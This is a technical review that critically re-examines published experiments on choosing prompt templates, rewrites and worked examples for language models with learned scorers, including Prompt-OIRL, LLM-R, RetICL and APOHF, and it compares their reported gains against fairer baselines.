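With 110 templates, self-critique on LLaMA-2 takes about 21 minutes of GPU time per question, and Prompt-OIRL takes about 5 seconds. A fixed template also needs only one call, so Prompt-OIRL saves time only compared with methods that run every template. Training the GSM8K scorer took 50 minutes on a laptop. The larger expense is collecting the logs, which would cost about $18 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K at $0.0004 per answer. A developer who has already benchmarked the templates already has these logs.

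### How large the gains are

Sun and colleagues varied the number of training templates from one to six and averaged the results over every possible choice of that many templates. These are the mean accuracies over the nine combinations of task model and problem set:

| Selection method | 1 training template | 5 training templates | 6 training templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best training template for all questions | 47.5% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
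| Answer in which the task model is most confident | 47.5% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Scorer, choosing among training templates | 47.5% | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Scorer, choosing among training and held-out templates | 59.0% | 64.1% | 64.6% |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains. With one training template, the 24.3% gain over the best training template is 11.5 percentage points. With five, the 8.8% gain over fixed selection is 5.2 points, and the 14.7% gain over model confidence is 8.2 points. Adding the held-out templates to the pool brings a gain of 1.8%, or a little over one point. The other four points of the gain over fixed selection come from choosing among the five training templates separately for each question.

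The comparison with one training template favors Prompt-OIRL, which could choose from at least eleven templates while the baseline had no choice. The baseline's 47.5% is the average accuracy of the six training templates used one at a time. A fairer baseline would use the same pool as Prompt-OIRL and choose one template for each task model and problem set. One can calculate this baseline from the best test-question results in the appendix. Choosing the best of the ten held-out templates this way gives an average accuracy of 60.0%, slightly more than Prompt-OIRL's 59.0%. Choosing from all sixteen gives 61.4%, which cuts Prompt-OIRL's lead with six training templates from 5.2 points to 3.2.

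This calculation slightly favours the fixed templates because it picks them by their test results. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) estimates how much such a choice can gain by luck. In its test on CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best of 36 templates should gain 2.7 points on average even if none is better than the starting template, and the observed gain was 1.9 points. That test used a noisier measure, accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst, so the effect on whole arithmetic sets should be smaller.

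### What a scorer can learn from one template

If every training record uses the same template, the records contain no evidence about which of two templates is better. The scorer can learn which questions are hard, but that affects all templates equally.

With the inputs that the appendix describes, the scorer should give every template in the pool the same score for a given question. The 1,536 numbers for the template are the same in every record, and a decision tree cannot split its data on a number that never varies. The choice of template would then depend only on how the program breaks ties.

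The reported results do not fit this description. In a transfer experiment, Sun and colleagues trained scorers on each of the three problem sets, with one template at a time, and tested them all on the same set with GPT-3.5. The chosen templates got 76.4%, 72.2% or 66.2%, depending on the training set. If all the scores were tied, the training set would not matter. Perhaps the program embeds the question and template together, as the notation in the main text suggests. Different templates could then get different scores, but the scorer would still have had no examples showing that one wording works better than another. The 24.3% gain is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can judge unfamiliar templates.

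### GSM8K and the constant guess

Sun and colleagues report how often each scorer correctly predicts success or failure on new questions. The figures need a base rate. If a task model gets 80% of questions wrong, a program that always predicts failure is right 80% of the time. The appendix gives the accuracy of the best of the six templates, which sets a limit on the base rate. For GSM8K:

| Task model | Accuracy of the best training template | Accuracy of a constant guess | Scorer with 1 training template | Scorer with 5 training templates |
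|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | At most 67.2%, guessing "right" | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| TigerBot-13B | 39.4% | At least 60.6%, guessing "wrong" | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.8% | At least 75.2%, guessing "wrong" | 77.3% | 72.6% |

For LLaMA-2, the scorer trained on five templates is less accurate than always guessing that the answer is wrong. The scorer trained on one template is more than 75.2% accurate, but 75.2% is only the minimum for that constant guess, because the other five templates get fewer questions right than the best one. LLaMA-2 was 20.5% accurate when judging its own answers, as one would expect if it approved nearly everything and about a fifth of the answers were correct. In that case, the constant guess would be about 80% accurate, more than either scorer.

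With five training templates, the scorer for GPT-3.5 has a precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) of 65.7%, almost the same as its accuracy of 65.6%. This happens when a scorer predicts success for nearly every record, so this one seems to have learned to guess success every time. TigerBot's scorer may have learned a little more, but the table gives only a lower limit for the accuracy it has to beat, which is that of always making the same guess.

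A scorer that predicts accuracy poorly can still choose well, because only its ranking of templates within a question matters. The task model's accuracy after selection is a better test, and two later papers report it for GSM8K. *QPO* (Kong, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports 87.5% for Prompt-OIRL with GPT-3.5, against 88.0% for a fixed step-by-step template. *TRPrompt* (Nica, Zakazov and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% against 85.6% with Llama-3-8B. Neither rerun found any gain on GSM8K from choosing a template for each question. Both groups ran Prompt-OIRL as a baseline for their own competing methods and had little reason to tune it, but they had no particular reason to favour the fixed template either.

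### A suspiciously good result on SVAMP

On SVAMP with GPT-3.5, Prompt-OIRL raised accuracy from 71.8% with the best training template to 89.4%. The ceiling was 90.3%, the share of questions that at least one of the sixteen templates in the tables answered correctly. The scorer achieved about 95% of the possible gain without seeing any answers. Some of the correct answers counted in that ceiling were presumably lucky, and nobody could predict those from the wording of the question.

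Overlap between the training and test questions may explain the advantage on SVAMP. SVAMP originally had 1,000 problems, but Sun and colleagues list 19,690 examples, split into 15,000 for training and 4,690 for testing. If the larger set contains copies or light rewrites of the same problems, many test questions would closely match a training question, and the scorer could learn which templates had worked on that question. The advantage disappears on GSM8K, which has a separate test set of 1,319 questions.

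Two other results are consistent with this conclusion. Sun and colleagues tested a method without a trained scorer, which finds the most similar training question and uses a template that worked on it. With six templates this method got 85.3%, while a perfect choice among the six would have got 88.2%. In the transfer experiment, a scorer trained on GSM8K got only 71.5%, about the same as the best fixed template. (The paper labels both experiments MAWPS, but their figures match those it gives elsewhere for SVAMP.) The conclusion is still an inference from the numbers, and a direct comparison of the two halves of the data could settle it.

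This one combination contributes about two of the 5.2 points that Prompt-OIRL gains on average with six training templates. In the rerun by Kong and colleagues, Prompt-OIRL gained much less on SVAMP, scoring 83.7% against 81.3% for the best fixed template. They used a pool of 150 templates and gave Prompt-OIRL more data than their own method, so a shortage of templates or data is unlikely to explain the smaller gain.

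### Automatic Prompt Selection

Prompt-OIRL relies on existing templates. Do, Hoang and colleagues (2024) generate their own in *Automatic Prompt Selection for Large Language Models*. They embed the training questions and group them by similarity into ten clusters. For each cluster, they give GPT-3.5 ten sample questions with answers and have it write three templates, for 30 in total. They reason that similar questions benefit from the same template, so a pool built from different clusters should include a suitable template for each kind of question.

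The training data comes from the ten questions nearest the centre of each cluster, which GPT-3.5 answers under the templates. A template is good for a question if its answer is close enough to the correct one, and bad otherwise. For each question, every good template forms a pair with every bad one, so 20 good and 10 bad templates give 200 pairs. A question gives no pairs if all the templates succeed or all fail. Training on pairs for the same question removes the part of the score that reflects question difficulty, which cannot help with choosing a template.

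The paper is unclear about which templates it compares. Its formula uses only the three templates from the question's cluster, which would give at most two pairs per question. But it reports 3,000 records, enough to cover all 30 templates on all 100 questions. Under the formula, the scorer would never be trained to compare templates from different clusters, though it has to do so in use.

The scorer is OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, adapted to output one number. Do and colleagues cite the Bradley–Terry model, but the loss they print is

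$$L = -\sum_{\text{good}}\sum_{\text{bad}} \log\big(s(x,p_{\text{good}}) - s(x,p_{\text{bad}}) + \epsilon\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a margin. The logistic function is missing, so this cannot work as written. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is 2.30 when the two scores are equal and −0.74 when the good template leads by 2, and it keeps falling without limit as the lead grows. If the bad template leads by 0.1 or more, the logarithm is undefined. These are the pairs from which the scorer most needs to learn, and an untrained scorer would get many of them wrong. The program presumably uses something else, such as the standard $-\log\sigma(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}})$.

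For a new question, the scorer ranks all 30 templates. The task model, again GPT-3.5, can answer under the top one, or under the top five with a majority vote on the final answer. Do and colleagues tested both versions on GSM8K, on MultiArith and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems:

| | GSM8K | MultiArith | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 74.60% | 98.89% | 58.26% |
| Best fixed template | 78.45% | 97.22% | 59.45% |
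| Top-scoring template | 79.14% | 99.45% | 63.78% |
| Vote among the top five | 81.49% | 100% | 64.57% |
| Number of test questions | 1,319 | 180 | 254 |

The fixed template has the highest accuracy on the training set, so comparing it with the top-scoring template is the fair test of per-query selection. The gains are 0.7, 2.2 and 4.3 points, or about nine, four and eleven questions. On MultiArith, using no template beats the fixed one and differs from the scorer's choice by only one question. The gain on AQuA is the most promising, but with 254 questions, a single accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points.

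On GSM8K, voting adds 2.4 points, while the scorer's choice adds 0.7. But voting takes five calls instead of one, and the fixed template was not given five calls. The nearest comparison uses APE, an earlier method that also has a language model write the templates. A vote among five APE templates got 77.6%, against 76.0% for one. APE's templates come from a different pool, however, so this does not show what voting among the five best fixed templates in the same pool would achieve. The effect of the number of votes also looks like noise. On AQuA, voting among five templates did better than using the top one alone, but voting among three or ten did worse, at 61.8%.

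The template pool seems to matter as much as the scorer. When Do and colleagues generated the templates without clustering, the scorer's top choice got 75.6% on GSM8K. This was 3.5 points lower than with clustering, and also lower than the best fixed template from the clustered pool.

Sun and colleagues had also tried training a scorer on pairs, to predict which of two templates is better. On the data that appear to be SVAMP, this scorer raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 85.5% for one trained on right/wrong labels with the same six templates. If the training data did contain close matches to the test questions, this comparison mostly measures which scorer memorized them better, and is weak evidence about which kind of label works better for new questions.

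### Choosing by the model's confidence

Both methods need correct answers for training. Another approach needs none, because it selects by how confident the task model is. Sun and colleagues had the task model answer under every template and report its confidence in each answer. Using the most confident answer gave 56.0% with six templates, less than the 59.4% from using the best template for every question.

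Gerych, Rizk and colleagues (2024), in *Who Knows the Answer?*, measure confidence by consistency instead of asking the model. The task model gives $N$ answers to the same question under the same template, and the confidence in answer $r_i$ is its total similarity to the others, divided by $N$:

$$\text{conf}(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

Similarity here measures overlap in wording. Confidence is high if most of the answers agree, but it is also high when a model makes the same mistake every time.

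Measuring confidence for every template would take many calls per question, so Gerych and colleagues predict it. They measure confidence once on a set of training questions. For a new question, they find its nearest neighbours in that set and give a small regression model each neighbour's recorded confidence and its distance from the new question. Each template has its own regression model, so the ranking of templates can change from question to question. If the nearest neighbours are too different from the new question, the system uses the template's average confidence.

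They tested four open models (FLAN-T5-XL, FLAN-UL2, MPT-30B and BLOOM) on StrategyQA, TriviaQA and a task that turns statements into questions. The templates were sets of three worked examples, six sets per task. The paper reports each combination of model and task separately, and the averages over all twelve are:

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over templates | 46.2% |
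| One template for all questions, chosen by average confidence | 51.6% |
| Template chosen for each question by predicted confidence | 52.0% |
| Template chosen for each question by measured confidence | 55.4% |
| Template chosen by predicted confidence, then the most typical of several answers | 59.1% |

Using the one template with the highest average confidence for every question gains 5.4 points over an average template. Choosing a template for each question by predicted confidence adds only 0.4 points more, and it made results worse in four of the twelve combinations. Choosing by measured confidence adds 3.8 points over the fixed template, so the choice of template matters for individual questions, but the regression models did not predict confidence well enough to capture most of that gain. Similarly, when choosing between language models, methods that use only the question perform far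 below the best achievable result.

The largest average gain, about 7 points, comes from sampling several answers under the chosen template and returning the one most similar to the rest. About 40% of that gain is due to MPT-30B on the statement task, where accuracy rose from 45.7% to 79.5%. Without that model and task pair, the average gain is 4.6 points. As with the votes in Automatic Prompt Selection, the fixed template was used to generate only one answer, so it is unclear whether it would have gained just as much from several.

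### Other tasks and newer scorers

Arithmetic may be a poor place to look for gains from per-query selection, because one careful step-by-step instruction suits most of the questions. In addition to the arithmetic tests, Kong and colleagues ran Prompt-OIRL on six language tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, including news classification, sentiment and reading comprehension. It averaged 68.5%, while the best of five methods that use one template per task averaged 64.2%. If one takes the best of these five methods separately for each task, the average rises to 66.4% and the gain shrinks to 2.1 points. The gain is also uneven:

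| Task | Best fixed template | Prompt-OIRL |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 70.3% | 78.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Emotion (tweets) | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 69.6% | 68.3% |

Most of the gain comes from topic and emotion labels, while the two multiple-choice sets that require commonsense reasoning show losses. When the prompts also contained six worked examples, Prompt-OIRL's lead over the best of the five methods fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, because the model can already infer the task from the examples and the instruction adds less.

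Kong and colleagues also used the scorer trained on LLaMA-2-7B to choose templates for three other models. On three of the tasks, without worked examples, the templates it chose averaged 0.7 to 1.3 points above templates written by people. Results for individual tasks ranged from 2.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. A scorer can therefore still help when the task model changes, but whether it will help on any one task is hard to predict.

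*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) finds a similar divide between arithmetic and other tasks when templates give the model an expert role. Fixed roles often did best on arithmetic, while roles chosen for each question often did as well or better on reading comprehension and commonsense questions. The model chose the question-specific roles itself, without a trained scorer, so the study suggests where choosing per question might help but does not test whether a scorer can make that choice.

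The task models in the original experiments are now very old. Stronger models make a scorer harder to train in one respect, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. Sun and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 on MAWPS, where most templates already led to correct answers. Selecting among six training templates still raised accuracy from 93.0% to 97.6%, but adding the held-out templates brought no further gain. MAWPS is also one of the two sets that Sun and colleagues split themselves, so the question of overlap applies here too.

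In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a newer, much larger scorer, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 11,530 prompts for logic puzzles, graduate-level science and legal questions. They ran each prompt ten times and labelled it a success if more than half of the answers were correct, so the labels depend much less on luck than Prompt-OIRL's, which are based on single answers. The scorer also learns to predict four other measures, including how consistent the answers are and how uncertain the model is about the question itself. It predicts success with 83.7% accuracy.

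Part of that accuracy may come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help in choosing among templates. One of the four measures is uncertainty about the question, which is the same for every template. But Chen and colleagues use the score to decide whether a prompt needs rewriting, and recognising hard questions is useful for that. If the predicted chance of success is below 50%, their system looks for the measure most responsible and rewrites the prompt to improve it.

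## Experiments with scorers that rank rewritten prompts and worked examples

A developer can also vary the wording of the question or the worked examples placed before it. This creates many more candidates, either thousands of possible rewrites or millions of past questions with their answers. Scoring every candidate for each new question would take too long, so most researchers use the scores to train a faster model to write or find good candidates.

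### Rewriting prompts for a particular model

In *MAPO*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue that the best wording depends on the task model as well as the question. They took prompts from nine datasets covering question answering, classification and text generation, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt 1,000 times without changing its meaning. The prompts include the question, so the rewrites rephrase it too. For example, a question about how people in Mexico refer to the largest Presbyterian church became, in the version for GPT-J, a request for "the term used by Mexicans to denote" that church.

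Chen and colleagues have the task model answer every rewritten prompt, then rank the rewrites by how well the answers match a reference answer. They first fine-tune a copy of the task model, the rewriter, to turn an original prompt into its best rewrite. They then train another copy as a reward model on pairs of better and worse rewrites, using the Bradley–Terry loss with a metric in place of a human judge. The reward model's input includes the rewrite but not the resulting answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to produce rewrites that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. In use, only the rewriter and the task model run.

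These are the average scores over the nine datasets:

| Task model | Original prompts | Fine-tuned rewriter | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 45.6 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 19.0 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 21.8 | 28.0 | 29.4 |

About three-quarters of the gain comes from imitating the best rewrites, which needs no reward model. The stage that uses the reward model adds about 1.4 points. Some scores are also so low that the gains are hard to interpret. On news classification, GPT-J went from 0% to 6.3% and LLaMA from 1.1% to 12.4%, but random guessing among the four topics would get about 25%. The models were probably not answering in the expected form, and the rewrites fixed this in some cases. On eight commonsense datasets outside the training data, the rewrites raised LLaMA's accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

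No ablation isolates the reward model's contribution. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of training the rewriter with its scores, and each alone improves on fine-tuning by 0.8 to 0.9 points. A better test would keep the reinforcement learning but replace the learned score with the measured quality of the answers. Two later systems, *PRL* (2025) and *TAPR* (2026), train this way, with the task model answering under each new prompt and the result determining the reward. When the training questions come with answers, a reward model can save calls to the task model, but it provides no information that the developer couldn't measure directly.

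Rewriting a prompt can also change the question, which choosing a template does not. In one original prompt, the question is whether "strong" correctly answers what a substance does when hydrogen bonds cause a tremendous force. The correct answer is that it freezes, so "strong" is wrong. In one of GPT-3.5's rewrites, the question is instead what term describes the force and whether "Powerful" would be right, which it arguably is. Comparison with the reference answer can filter out such rewrites in training, but nothing checks the rewrites that the rewriter produces for new questions.

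### Do models prefer different wordings?

The evidence in MAPO for model-specific preferences is weak. Chen and colleagues show that the three models' scores on the same prompts have different distributions, but this would also happen if one model were simply better than another. The final rewrites also differ in style. For example, BLOOM's version of the question about the church is in the passive voice, and LLaMA's uses the phrase "commonly used term". But with 1,000 rewrites that mean nearly the same thing, small random differences would be enough for a different rewrite to score highest for each model.

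A direct test would give each model the rewrites chosen for another model and check whether its accuracy falls. The main experiments do not include this swap, but researchers have tried it with worked examples.

### Ranking worked examples by likelihood

A common way to choose worked examples is to search past questions for the ones most similar to the new question. The search can compare words, using the standard algorithm BM25, or embeddings, using a model such as SBERT. In *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) instead train a retriever, LLM-R, to find examples that help the task model. Their pool contains 6.3 million examples from the training sets of many tasks.

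For each training question $x$ with correct answer $y$, BM25 first finds a set of candidates. LLaMA-7B then reads each candidate $(x_i,y_i)$ followed by the question, and the candidate's rank depends on the log-likelihood of the correct answer,

$$\log p(y \mid x, x_i, y_i)$$

This takes one pass through the model and gives a finer signal than a right-or-wrong label. A reward model learns to score one highly ranked candidate above several poorly ranked ones. With a single poorly ranked candidate, its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

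The reward model is a cross-encoder, so it takes the question and the candidate together as input. It also takes the correct answer, because the ranking depends on it. If the question is whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, a similar worked example with the answer "yes" may make the task model more likely to answer "yes", which helps if "yes" is correct and hurts otherwise. The reward model therefore can't be used on new questions, where the correct answer isn't yet known.

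Wang and colleagues therefore train the retriever to imitate the reward model using only the question. The retriever turns the question and each example into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The lists for the whole pool of examples can be computed in advance, so a new question requires only one more list and a fast search. The trained retriever can then find new candidates for another round of training.

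With eight examples per question and LLaMA-7B as the task model, two rounds of training gave these average scores:

| Type of task (number of datasets) | Random examples | SBERT | LLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (5) | 50.9 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Paraphrase (3) | 56.6 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (3) | 67.2 | 64.2 | 70.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning (3) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
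| Factual questions (3) | 40.4 | 48.5 | 48.7 |
| Reading comprehension (4) | 58.1 | 60.6 | 59.0 |
| All datasets (30) | 57.9 | 62.1 | 66.5 |

LLM-R scores 4.4 points higher than SBERT, and more than half of that gain comes from the five datasets in the first row. Similar examples can show the model how to label pairs of sentences, but they help less when the answer depends on knowledge or reasoning. For a question about how to keep a bathroom mirror from fogging up, LLM-R retrieved an example about tidying a filled-in eyebrow, which has the same format but doesn't help answer the question.

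Wang and colleagues also tested the reward model's contribution, after one round of training:

| Training signal for the retriever | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 65.7 |
| LLaMA's likelihoods, without a reward model | 65.2 |
| Best candidate only | 64.9 |
| Reward model without the correct label | 63.8 |

The learned score beats the raw likelihoods by only half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to scale: the likelihoods are tightly bunched for some questions and widely spread for others, which makes them harder to imitate. Hiding the label makes the reward model worse than none at all. (The paper calls this label the ground truth but marks it with the symbol for the example's own answer, so it is not entirely clear which one they hid.)

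Unlike MAPO, LLM-R was tested with one model ranking the training candidates for another. When GPT-Neo-2.7B ranked them instead of LLaMA-7B, LLaMA's average rose slightly, from 65.7 to 66.0. GPT-Neo scored 61.3 with LLaMA's rankings and 61.7 with its own. The two models therefore seem to benefit from mostly the same examples. Better examples matter less to stronger models. LLM-R's lead over BM25 was 7.4 points on GPT-Neo, 4.2 on LLaMA-13B and 0.4 on GPT-3.5-turbo, though the last test used different prompt formats.

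### A reward head that does not need the answer

LLM-R scores each example separately, but examples can repeat or complement one another, and their order can matter. In *Large Language Models Know What Makes Exemplary Contexts*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2024) score ordered sets of three examples. For each training question, they build 12 sets and rank them by the likelihood that Llama-3-8B gives the correct answer. They then add a small two-layer network, the reward head, to the frozen Llama-3-8B. The reward head takes a set and the question as input, and they train it on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked sets with the Bradley–Terry loss. It doesn't need the correct answer as input, so it could score sets for new questions. Long and colleagues use its scores only in training, as the reward for a second small component that picks the examples one at a time. After each choice, the model processes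 the question again with the examples picked so far.

On seven classification tasks, the average accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 72.6% for the better of two embedding searches and 75.1% for a retriever trained with the method of Wang and colleagues. Most of the lead over that retriever comes from one dataset, where the model must pick which of two statements goes against common sense (80.7% against 70.2%). On the other six, the two methods average 76.0% and 75.9%.

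The reward head itself made a large difference. Long and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the raw log-likelihood as the reward:

| | SST-2 (film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | RTE (whether a sentence follows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 85.8% | 68.6% |
| Raw log-likelihood as reward | 90.0% | 84.3% | 66.8% |
| Reward head | 93.3% | 87.4% | 75.8% |

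This is the best evidence that a learned score can be more useful than the measurement it was trained on, although RTE has only 277 test questions. The learned score may help by smoothing out noise and differences in scale. Rescaling the likelihoods within each question might do the same, but the ablation does not test this.

The trained system also uses few examples. On SST-2 it picked from about 60 of the 5,000 available, while one of the embedding searches used nearly 1,500. Part of its advantage may therefore come from finding examples that work well for most questions, which is closer to fixed selection than to choosing for each question.

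### Training on correct answers

*RetICL* (Scarlatos and Lan, 2023) also picks examples one at a time, but bases the reward on the task model's actual answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and half on how confident the model is in its solution. If $p$ is the typical probability per token (roughly, per word) in the solution, the reward is $p$ for a correct answer and $p - 1$ for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore always earns at least as much as a wrong one, and within each group, more confident answers earn more. Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on each of two maths datasets.

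They compared RetICL with a classifier that, like Prompt-OIRL, learns from past trials to predict whether an answer will be correct. The task model was OpenAI's Codex, with two examples per question:

| Selection method | TabMWP (maths with tables) | GSM8K (word problems) | QASC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.0% | 57.2% | 70.4% |
| Most similar | 89.0% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Correctness classifier | 77.2% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
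| RetICL | 88.6% | 66.1% | 76.1% |

Choosing examples by similarity works well on TabMWP because many of its problems differ only in names and numbers. On GSM8K, RetICL gains 6.4 points over similarity, but little of that gain may come from choosing examples separately for each problem. The correctness classifier used only four different examples across the test set. A simplified version of RetICL used three and got 66.3%, slightly more than the full version, which used 97 examples. A developer could get much the same result on GSM8K by finding a few good examples and using them for every problem.

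Scarlatos and Lan also tried 100 examples one at a time on each problem, and at least one led to a correct answer on about 98% of problems in each dataset. They conclude that example selection could improve a lot. But luck inflates this figure too. If each example had an independent 4% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of the 100 would succeed about 98% of the time.

### Newer scorers

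Later work has tried to make the training signal more useful or easier to obtain. In *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found that for most questions, only a small share of the candidate examples help. Their method, GenICL, trains the task model itself to distinguish candidates that make the correct answer likely from those that make it unlikely. Its scores average 67.2 over 19 datasets, against 64.6 for LLM-R and 62.9 for an embedding search. Leaving the unhelpful candidates out of training lowered accuracy on yes/no reading questions from 78.1% to 71.2%. The gains are again largest in judging pairs of sentences, and are at most about one point on three commonsense datasets.

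GenICL found more mixed results on whether examples chosen by one model work for another. On three of four datasets, LLaMA-7B did almost as well with examples chosen by GPT-Neo as with its own. On PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, it scored 59.3% with GPT-Neo's examples and 63.9% with its own.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) introduces DiSP, which samples sets of examples and uses small classifiers to predict whether a particular task model will answer correctly with each set. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) fit a linear score for sets of examples and collect training data by repeatedly testing only the most promising sets, which cut calls to the language model by 87% without loss of performance.

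Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, do not train on the task model's results at all. They use decision models, which are language models built to give probabilities for a set of options. The decision model reads the question and a candidate example with its label, and estimates the probability that the example would be useful. It does not see the correct answer. Song and colleagues then train a small network to imitate these scores, and use it to search for good sets of four among the 20 most similar examples. Average accuracy on five classification datasets was:

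| Task model | Most similar examples | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The same network scored candidates for all six task models, so a scorer can improve a model's results without being tailored to that model. A related network still raised the scores of the two smallest models by 1.6 and 2.0 points when its training data excluded the dataset it was tested on. Song and colleagues also ran DiSP on the first four models. It averaged 72.6%, slightly below the 73.0% for similar examples, but they restricted it to the same 20 candidates, which may have lowered its average.

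Other researchers measure the effect of each example directly instead of relying on a learned judgement. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) rewards a selector for the drop in a model's error each time it adds an example. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) applies the idea to a robot, running it ten times with each of 60 random sets of five demonstrations, then fitting a linear model to estimate how much each demonstration contributes to success. Each demonstration gets a single value, so the top five form a fixed selection.

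### When the best choice is no example

All these experiments assume that worked examples help, which is often false for newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several selection methods on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of maths problems. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, recent strong models usually did no better than with none, and sometimes did worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found larger losses for models trained to reason at length. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The solutions were high-quality and relevant, so a better scorer might not have helped.

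Worked examples can also lower the accuracy of small models. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B classified 89.7% of film reviews correctly without examples, but only 58.8% with the four most similar ones and 57.9% with the four chosen by the small network. The network always had to choose four examples, so it could not avoid this loss. A developer can fix that by adding the question without examples to the candidate pool, provided that the scorer is also trained on such cases.

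## Experiments with scores learned from human or model preferences

When a task such as writing an email has no answer key, a developer can choose a template by having a person or a judge model compare pairs of answers. But each comparison takes a person's time or a call to the judge model, and 200 templates form 19,900 pairs, so the method has to decide which pairs to compare. Statisticians call this a dueling bandit problem. A learner repeatedly picks two options, finds out only which one won, and tries to identify the best option in as few comparisons as possible.

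### One round of APOHF

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) choose one template for a whole task this way in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*. Their algorithm is APOHF (automated prompt optimization with human feedback). To build a pool of 200 candidate instructions, they repeatedly show GPT-3.5 five sample inputs with their outputs and ask what the instruction was. An embedding model, MPNet, turns each instruction into a list of numbers.

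Each round starts by fitting a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to all the comparisons so far. The network takes the numbers that represent a template and outputs a score, $h(p)$. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights.

The first template for the next comparison, $p_1$, is the one with the highest score. The second is

$$p_2 = \arg\max_{p}\; h(p) + \nu\,\lVert \nabla h(p) - \nabla h(p_1)\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

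The gradient $\nabla h(p)$ describes how the score of $p$ would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. If two templates have similar gradients, their scores rise and fall together, and comparing them adds little information. The matrix $V$ records the pairs already compared and shrinks the gradient differences that those pairs have covered. The second term is therefore large for templates whose score relative to $p_1$ is still uncertain, and $\nu$ scales this term.

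Suppose three templates have predicted scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and the uncertainty relative to the first is 0.1 for the second and 1.5 for the third. With $\nu = 1$, the third template gets a total of 2.5 and the second gets 1.9, so the user compares answers from the first and third templates. The algorithm adds the user's choice to the records and fits a new network from scratch. After the last round, it returns the highest-scoring template among those it has compared.

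Lin and colleagues found that picking pairs at random gave worse results, and so did setting $\nu$ to zero. The second test is less informative than it looks, because a template has no uncertainty relative to itself. With $\nu = 0$, the formula therefore picks the same template twice, and the comparison provides no new information.

### A simulated user

No people took part in these experiments. For 30 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms or sorting words, Lin and colleagues measured each template's accuracy on 20 questions and used it as the hidden score in the Bradley–Terry model. They then drew each "preference" at random with the resulting probability. Over 150 rounds, APOHF found more accurate templates on average than random search, a linear version of the method, or an approach that trains ten networks instead of one. Some of its best templates at different stages were:

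| Task | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 45% (add the prefix "un-") | 70% after 10 rounds (give the opposite) |
| Word sorting | 40% | 85% after 60 rounds |
| Larger of two animals | 30% (choose the second animal) | 100% after 120 rounds (choose the larger one) |
| Sentiment | 0% (give negative responses) | 90% after 120 rounds (say whether the input is positive or negative) |

Many candidate instructions misdescribe the task, so much of the gain comes from finding one that describes it correctly. Choosing among six sensible ways to request step-by-step reasoning is harder.

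The simulated user is also unusually reliable. Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10 to keep the feedback from being too noisy. If accuracies in the pool have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, one extra right answer out of 20 raises a template's score by 2.5, and the simulated user prefers that template 92% of the time. Without rescaling, the rate would be 51%. A real user sees only one answer from each template. Even a user who always spots a right answer has to choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. If one template is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, independently, this user prefers the better template only 65% of the time, while the simulated user almost always prefers it.

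Real users would therefore probably need to make many more comparisons. When Lin and colleagues added noise, APOHF's lead shrank, and at the highest noise levels all the methods performed about equally. The accuracies in the table are also somewhat inflated by luck, because they come from the same 20 questions that generated the preferences.

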